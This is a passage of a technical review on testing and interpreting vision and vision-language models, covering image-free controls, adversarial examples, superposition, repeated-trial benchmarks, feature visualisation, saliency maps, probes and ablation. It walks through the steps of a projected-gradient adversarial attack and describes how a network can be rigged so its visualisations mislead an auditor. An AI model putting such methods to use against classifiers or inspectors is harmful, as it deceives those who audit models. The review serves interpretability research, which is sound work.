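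Asadi and colleagues also cleaned the tests by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4 per cent. That is below chance, which suggests that the cleaning, besides removing giveaways, favours questions with misleading text, since it keeps only those that all three models got wrong from the text alone. The cleaned test can help to compare the three models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but GPT-5.1's score on it does not measure how well the model sees.

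If a model regularly fails a question without the image and answers it correctly with the image, the text alone does not explain its success. Something in the image mattered, though it could have been a background or a scanner's label. Success without the image is harder to interpret, because a model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) accepts that the output alone cannot show whether the model did so.

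*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) withheld the question as well as the image, showing only the answer options to test whether they give the answer away. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the right image with a blank one and with a real image of the right kind that belongs to another question. Training models to decline when the evidence was missing eliminated unfounded answers to blank images, but some remained for the wrong images. The wrong-image control is harder to pass because a model can learn to notice a blank image without learning to check whether a scan supports its answer.

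Several of these studies also report how often a model answers when it should decline. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models without relevant images and found that they answered 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of the time. This is a serious fault in a medical assistant, but it is different from poor vision, because a model that answers questions about a missing X-ray might still read a real one well.

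### Failure and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, interprets failures using a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float without support. Their poor hand control hides what they know. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim, sign language. Nim still did not learn its grammar, which made it more likely that the competence was missing.

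Firestone asks researchers to make similar allowances when they compare people with networks, and describes three ways of doing so.

- Limit the network as people are limited. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see a picture through a screen and an eye. In one experiment, researchers put a model of the retina in front of several CNNs and looked for changes that would make them call a cat a dog. The altered cats looked doglike to people too.
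- Limit people as the network is limited. Some CNNs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the original statistical analysis, though agreement stayed above chance in the re-analysis. This is a low bar, since a pattern can look more like a crossword than a bagel without looking much like either.
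- Give each the version of the task that suits it. People's accuracy drops abruptly when a patch cut from a photograph shrinks below a certain size, while that of CNNs had seemed to decline gradually. But the experimenters had chosen the patches for people. With patches chosen for CNNs, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly as well.

Firestone also cites the CNN that acquired a shape bias after training on repainted images as evidence that CNNs can classify by shape when their training demands it. This shows that the architecture can learn to classify by shape, but not that the original network had a hidden ability to do so, because the retrained CNN is a different network. Claims about competence need to specify whether they concern a trained network or everything its architecture could learn.

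One difference between people and CNNs remained after the allowances. Nine CNNs learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task easy, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the CNNs, so Firestone concludes that the difference is real.

When a behavioural test compares a network with people, the people need to be tested too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do.

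### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a network give the wrong label. The attacker adjusts the image and leaves the weights as training set them. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog so that the network labels it "airplane".

1. Set a limit on the change to each pixel. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.
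2. Compute the error L that the network would be making if "airplane" were the right answer, and work out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would reduce L.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that reduces L.
4. Pull back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeat from step 2.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ten such steps to attack a ResNet18, a small CNN. The network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It gave the intended wrong label to 99.6 per cent of the altered images. A new ResNet18, trained from a different random start, also gave the intended wrong label to 52.1 per cent of them.

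The failure shows that the label depends on details that people overlook. It does not show that the network is unable to recognise dogs, because it still does so in ordinary photographs. The transfer to a second network also needs explaining, because an accident of one network's weights should not usually affect another.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attack exploits faint patterns that really do predict the class. They call these patterns non-robust features, using "feature" for any number f(x) computed from an image x, and not for a direction in a layer. With two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern is useful if

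average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this stays true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose f averages 0.1 on dogs (+1) and −0.1 on cats (−1). It is useful. If an invisible change can shift it by 0.5 either way, an attacker can make the average of y·f(x) equal to −0.4, and the pattern now points to the wrong class.

To test the idea, they changed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. The wrong class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, where every dog, for example, became a "frog". To a person, the images looked almost unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10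 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Crawford and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |

The last row is the most informative. A network that had learned only from what people can see in those images would label every dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network scored far above chance (10 per cent on CIFAR-10), so the alterations must have carried patterns that also distinguish the classes in ordinary photographs. The ordinary network must be sensitive to these patterns too, because the alterations came from attacking it. The experiment does not show how much of the ordinary network's normal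 accuracy depends on them.

The random-label result is weaker evidence because, as *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed, the attack also adds faint traces of robust patterns. A simple classifier restricted to ten such patterns reached 23.5 per cent accuracy after training on the random-label images, but 6.8 per cent, below chance, after training on the fixed-label ones.

If the patterns matter as much as Ilyas and colleagues think, explaining a network in terms of fur, ears and snouts would leave out part of what determines its labels. Ilyas and colleagues infer that, as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

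### Errors, artefacts and superposition

Some adversarial examples are plain errors. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the right label. The attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent of the altered images fooled a new network. Training a network on such images with fixed wrong labels gave 2.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7 per cent for the standard attack. The alterations evidently carried almost no useful information about the classes.

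Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. Classifiers had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could still classify images correctly after changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, but a ResNet18 that had memorised the wrong labels misclassified images after changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accept both results and reply that they never claimed fragile patterns explain every adversarial example.

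How common each kind is depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each alteration shifted the outputs of four other networks with the same design and training, then compared that shift with the usual difference between two real images from the classes concerned. When alterations were limited to 1/255, 64 per cent of successful attacks produced less than a tenth of that difference, which suggests they exploited errors peculiar to one network. At 8/255, 0.2 per cent did. These estimates assume that networks trained from different seeds learn similar predictive patterns.

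A pattern that predicts an object's class may not be a property of the object. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls for a theory of artefacts, meaning regular by-products of how a system processes its input. Lens flare, for example, comes from the camera's lens, but it reliably indicates a bright light near the edge of the frame, so someone who understands it can learn from it. On this view, a pattern's predictive success does not settle whether researchers should treat it as a discovery about the objects or as a side effect of the network's processing.

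There is some evidence that the patterns depend on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that networks trained with three methods that do not use labels can hardly use these patterns, whereas robust patterns work nearly as well as ordinary images. This fits Buckner's suspicion, although a real property of dogs could also be useful to one training method and not to another.

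*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks inside the network for the cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, features (again, directions in a layer's activations) overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can add up these small effects. If 100 features each overlap a "dog" feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises "dog" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though each contributes only 0.005.

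They tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 artificial features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced both. *Toy Models of Superposition* had reported the link between superposition and vulnerability but made no firm claim that it extends to real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues for the link, partly using evidence from toy models.

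The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18s and found that the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in networks trained to resist attacks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say that they have no other explanation. But resistant networks may discard fine detail, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct however much the remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack made 2.8 times as many autoencoder features active in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18. Their account predicts this, but any attack that pushes activations outside their usual range might have the same effect. The decisive experiment would change only the superposition in a real network, and they note that nobody has a way to do this.

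The superposition and fragile-pattern explanations may both be correct, because superposition describes how a small change spreads through a network, while fragile patterns concern what information the change carries. Gorton and Lewis themselves explain the relabelling experiment by proposing that the alterations contain overlapping traces of useful features.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

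Today's best models also make mistakes on unaltered images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. One asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues required that at least three of four people solve each original. Because they also selected questions that some model in an earlier panel had got wrong, the results show where models are weak but do not estimate how often they fail in everyday use.

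Each model answered every question six times. The strict score for a family is the probability that four tries at each of its four questions are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability for that question is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

and the family's score is the product of the four probabilities. A single mistake in 24 answers leaves accuracy at 96 per cent but cuts the family's score to 5/15, or 33 per cent.

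The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86 per cent. Part of this drop occurs because a model has more chances to fail over 16 answers in a row than over one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered 16 questions in a row correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Its strict score was higher, at 92.4 per cent, because it kept missing the same few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries.

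Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability, since the models solved nearly every family of questions at least once. But a family counts as solved if a model gives one correct answer to any of its four questions. A model that always misses one variant may well lack some ability, even if that ability is narrower than the skill the family was meant to test.

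Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, most often errors about position or direction (31 per cent) and counting (23 per cent). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72 per cent. Additional reasoning helped little on vision questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score on them only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent, compared with an increase from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions.

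Buckner's warning about inflated human standards applies here. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores on the whole set. Each person tried an original once and never saw its variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent. The strict score is useful to anyone who needs a dependable system, but it does not show that people are more consistent than models.

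### Which checks a claim needs

To infer from correct answers that a model used an image, researchers need to test the model without the image, without telling it that the image is missing, and ideally also with an incorrect image of the same kind. Repeating the question can't replace this control, because a model can give the same answer every time from the text alone.

Showing that a model can do something reliably requires both repeated trials and close variants of the same question. In one family of four spatial questions from Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. A test with just one of the four questions would have made the models look either competent or largely incapable, depending on the question, and repeating it would have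 reinforced that impression.

Claims that a model cannot do something need the same two checks and a fair comparison. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole, nearly meets these requirements. Seven people averaged 66 per cent on a sample of its questions, and three models did worse on the same questions under the same scoring. Detection improved when prompts told models what to look for, so part of the original failure came from prompts that did not make the task clear. The hardest tasks remained difficult even with the added guidance.

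None of these tests shows which part of a model caused a failure. When a vision-language model miscounts mugs, the vision network may have failed to separate them, or the language model may have failed to use the result. Distinguishing these two cases requires evidence from the activations.

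## Looking inside without intervening: visualisations, saliency maps, probes and labels

The simplest way to get evidence from inside a network is to record its activations without changing them. Most such methods can show only that a property of the image correlates with an activation, or that a classifier can recover the property from the activations (decodability). Saliency maps do measure an effect on the output, but only the effect of tiny changes to pixels.

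### The images that excite a unit most

To find the images that activate a unit most strongly, a researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each and looks at the top few. If the top nine all show dog heads, the unit's highest activations are associated with dog heads or with something else the photographs share, such as fur.

Nine photographs are also a tiny and unusual sample. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's performance on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, a channel's top 15 photographs accounted for 0.258 per cent of its total effect and its top 100 for 1.522 per cent. These photographs matter more than most, since 15 is only 0.03 per cent of 50,000, but even the top tenth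 accounted for only 31 per cent of the effect.

A unit can respond strongly to one kind of image and weakly to quite another. One late channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would call it a snow detector. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled and so on, where each word stands for the probability that the image shows that thing. Researchers can test such a description because it predicts the unit's activation for any new image, including those that activate it weakly.

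### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation generates an image rather than choosing an existing one. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the pixels step by step, as the adversarial attack described earlier does, but it starts from random noise, aims to raise the unit's activation and doesn't limit each pixel to a small change. The process typically takes several hundred steps, and the program shifts or rotates the image slightly between them.

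Without the shifts and rotations, the procedure tends to produce adversarial patterns that mean nothing to a person. The picture therefore depends partly on its makers' choices, most of which they tuned on one network, InceptionV1.

If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, they can't reveal whether the grass matters. Gradient ascent can help, because it should add grass only if grass raises the activation. But it still shows only a maximum. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells an example about a unit that responds to random static. The optimal image for that unit may be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all static and the most probable picture, even though practically every real sample of static is speckled.

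### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E, trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the pictures that arise during feature visualisation, and connected the three units as follows, with k a large constant:

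B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose the donut unit outputs 5 and the feather unit outputs 8. On a photograph, the classifier outputs 1, which suppresses the donut signal, so the new unit outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. On a synthetic picture, the classifier outputs 0, which suppresses the feather signal, so the new unit outputs 5, the same as the donut unit. Gradient ascent on the new unit therefore produces a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier identifies correctly. Manipulating the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A different method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation and left the network's accuracy unchanged.

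This is a problem for an auditor who inspects someone else's network, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised ten images for the output unit of each of ten classes, then compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to cat photographs in those layers as pictures of pizza or airplanes were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

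They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. This is good evidence against using a visualisation as a guide to the earlier layers. It is weaker evidence about what the output unit responds to most strongly, because different patterns in the early layers could lead to the same late features. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit pass this check automatically because they are natural images.

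### What the proofs assume

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any visualisation of this kind can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations, f_max and f_min. The user then has to predict f(x) for a new image.

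A user who ignores the visualisation and always guesses halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem states that if the user knows only that f is a neural network, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For every f there is another network with the same visualisation, on which the user's prediction is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 for some image.

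The proof is easy to follow for an "image" of one pixel. Let f₁ stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise linearly to 1 at x = 1. Let f₂ rise linearly from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stay there. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so they can share a visualisation. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction the user makes for that point will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions, and the user can't tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

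Extra knowledge about f helps only when it is very strong.

| What the user knows about f | Can the user reliably predict f(x)? | Or at least whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, or never changes direction (monotonic), or only curves upwards (convex) | No | No |
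| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

These are worst-case results. They count an error on any possible grid of pixels, including ones that no camera would produce, and assume the user has no information about the training images. They rule out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but they don't show how often training produces a unit with a misleading one, which Geirhos and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, because two units can share their top ten and differ on every other image. Trained networks do contain units whose top images are a poor guide to their other responses, such as the channel that responds to both snow and dogs.

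### Saliency maps

A saliency map concerns one image and one output. The simplest kind is the gradient. For each pixel xᵢ, it gives ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score S changes as that pixel gets brighter. This measurement is exact only for tiny changes. A score may barely respond to small changes in a dog's ear and still fall sharply if the ear is removed. The map also doesn't show why the score is sensitive to a region. A bright patch on the ear could mean that the score depends on the ear's outline or on its fur.

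Several variants are designed to make the maps clearer. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, and integrated gradients sums gradients over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the real image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

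In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly did, even when all the weights were random.

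In integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, the sign of each value marks a pixel as counting for or against the class. These signs became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird's outline remained visible. The outline remained because the values also depend on the pixels' brightness. If S = 3x₁ + 3x₂ and the pixels are x₁ = 1 (white) and x₂ = 0 (black), the gradient is 3 for both, but gradient × input is 3 for the white pixel and 0 for the black one. Black pixels get 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background will appear in the map even if the weights are random.

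In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Some of the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Edges often coincide with what people expect a network to look at, so a map of edges can be convincing for reasons unrelated to the network.

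*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld's objection that the check's outcome depends on the data and that researchers therefore shouldn't rank saliency methods by it alone. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, and similar maps would not prove the method faulty. Researchers still use the check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies earlier methods so that the image's structure disappears from the map when the weights are random, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to maps from a new kind of ViT. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that scattered spots over the image according to the weights would also pass. Testing whether a map marks the right pixels requires a network for which those pixels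 are already known, such as one with a planted shortcut.

Saliency maps may also fail to help the people who look at them. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which the maps did not improve people's predictions of what a question-answering network would do, and another in which they helped only slightly.

### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled images through it, collects one layer's activations h and trains the classifier

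p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well a weighted sum of activations separates the classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that the classes a network was trained on become steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next.

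A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the property. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed untrained networks. A probe could read the colour of artificial objects perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early CNN. When the images were large letters made of small letters, probes for the large letter and for the small letter were each right more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance. Random filters evidently preserve much of the image. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little without the score for the same architecture before training. The study of figure and ground in ViTs made this comparison.

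Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, with the other properties unrelated to the label. Training made the relevant property easier to decode and the others harder, but the others could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy. For example, a network trained to classify shape still carried information about colour, which did not help with its task.

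They also trained networks on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable in AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode in some layers than before training. Comparing a network with its untrained version can thus show which properties training strengthened, but not whether the network's answers depend on them.

### Matching units to labelled objects

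*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that labels each unit automatically. The method relies on images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
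2. For each image, enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the area M where it exceeds that threshold.
3. Compare M with the area L that people labelled with a concept, such as "dog", and add up the results over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

IoU (intersection over union) is the area that M and L share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 if the two always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit's label is its highest-scoring concept, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

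That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked areas total 1,000 pixels, the dogs total 4,000 and the overlap is 400. The score is 400 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 400) = 0.087, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though it marks only a tenth of the dog pixels and 60 per cent of its marked area lies elsewhere. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples in the original paper reach only 0.3, and that few units in the network with the most detectors exceed 0.04. Scores are low partly because a unit's marked area covers only about 0.5 per cent of the images. If a concept covers 5 per cent, even a unit that marks nothing outside it can't score above about 0.1. A low score may therefore mean that the unit detects something else, or that it detects the concept but marks only a small part of it.

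The labels also depend on the vocabulary. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method can only assign concepts from its labelled collection, and only one to each unit. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the method's labels for AlexNet, and the judges approved 71 per cent of those for the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent of those for the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 per cent. All these figures exclude units that earlier human labels had failed to describe.

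Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that last layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, which suggests that a CNN's own units correspond to nameable concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do.

### Testing people's understanding of a unit

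If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what the unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could do this. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and others that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

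Ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, included as a simple baseline. They also answered faster with photographs. In a further experiment with 23 people, photographs again worked better, and experts did no better than lay people. Feature visualisations are therefore informative, but less so than a method that only requires sorting photographs.

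*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks had between 6.8 million weights (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every network, and neither larger networks nor more training images improved their scores.

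The new photographs in these tests were the ones that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues instead drew the strongly activating photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but the ResNet-50 measurements showed that these responses account for very little of the unit's effect on the network.

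### A control with uninformative examples

Another weakness of the two-choice task is that a participant can answer correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references are full of corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other is probably the answer, even if the participant has no idea what the unit detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. People scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT, when they should have scored 50 per cent.

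In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the ViT 80 per cent, so the ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to understand. Subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order, leaving 23.0 points for the ResNet-50 (83 − 60.0) and 26.4 for the ViT (80 − 53.6).

Another reasonable correction is to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the maximum possible gain, since a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. By this measure, the ResNet-50 gains 23.0 / 40.0, or 57.5 per cent, and the ViT 26.4 / 46.4, or 56.9 per cent, which is practically a tie. The control shows convincingly that raw scores on this task are not comparable between networks, but it doesn't establish that the ViT's units are easier to understand.

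### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. The features they tested were directions found by sparse autoencoders, because single units are often polysemantic. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and one on the most active spot scores 100. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in their own words. Software then measured how well each description fitted the images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

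The analysis covered 377 participants and about 13,400 responses. It compared two ViTs trained on labelled images with four foundation models, trained on very large collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. Of the two supervised networks, ViT-B matches the foundation models in size and ViT-S is smaller. The last column shows how the same clicks score against heat maps made by a different method.

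| | Localizability | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Localizability, other heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 57.8 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on every measure, including the rescored clicks. The evidence that supervised networks do better in general is weaker, because ViT-S falls behind DINOv3 and CLIP when the heat maps change. The design may also favour supervised networks, because all the images came from ImageNet and Colin and colleagues chose features for their importance in predicting ImageNet labels, a task much closer to what the supervised networks were trained for.

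People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement. Features scored better when their activity was confined to a small part of the image. Across the six networks, this concentration correlated strongly with localizability (0.91, where 1 means identical rankings). ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with localizability, but a sample of six networks could easily miss a moderate correlation.

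### Features that people can name but the network may not use

A feature's name describes what activates it. Whether the network uses the feature depends on how later layers process its activation. A channel could be active on every dog and nothing else, but have only zero-weight connections to the next layer. It would have no effect on the network's output, even though the photographs that activate it most would all show dogs, Network Dissection would label it "dog", and people would predict its activity perfectly.

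The rotation experiment supports the same point with a real network. Bau and colleagues note that if the next layer undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, with 80 per cent fewer nameable concepts among its units. The network therefore didn't need units that people can name to perform as it did. Units that people can't name can also matter. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that easily understood units may be less important to a network than others, and adversarial attacks exploit faint patterns that people can't see but that can affect the label a network gives an image.

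Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing features with a large estimated influence on the label. But they estimated that influence from the gradient of a linear classifier they had trained on top of each network, so it concerns what that classifier uses. The estimate also doesn't show whether a feature's name is accurate. If people call a feature "wheels" but it responds to any dark circle, it may well help the classifier recognise cars, but it would still be wrong to say that the classifier recognises them by their wheels.

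## Removing parts of a network

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers can remove the unit and measure what changes. In an ablation, they run the network as usual but overwrite one part's activation with a value that carries no information about the image. The part may be a single unit, a whole layer or a direction in the activations, such as a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Everything else stays as training left it. The part's importance is the increase in error:

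importance = error with the part overwritten − error of the intact network

An ablation always puts something in as well as taking something out, so some of the measured damage may come from the new value.

### Choosing the replacement

The simplest way to remove a unit is to replace its activation with zero, but this can make a unit look vital when it carries almost no information about the image. Suppose a unit's activation h stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every image, and a later unit computes ReLU(2h − 9). The later unit's output then stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Fixing h at 5 makes that output always 1, which is never off by more than 0.2, so a constant can replace the first unit with little error. Setting h to 0 instead makes the sum −9, so the later unit outputs 0 on every image, and this disrupts whatever depends on it.

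Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. In deletion, later layers lose information about the image. In what they call spoofing, the new value adds false information, so the network may treat a dog photograph as if it showed a cat, or later layers may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the part contributed. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson use the constant a* that does the least damage:

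a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the images x

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. A training procedure starts from the part's average activation and adjusts it step by step to find a*.

No replacement that doesn't depend on the image can do less damage on average than a*. By definition, a* does the least average damage of any constant. Drawing a random value each time can't do better, because the expected damage is then an average of the damage done by different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

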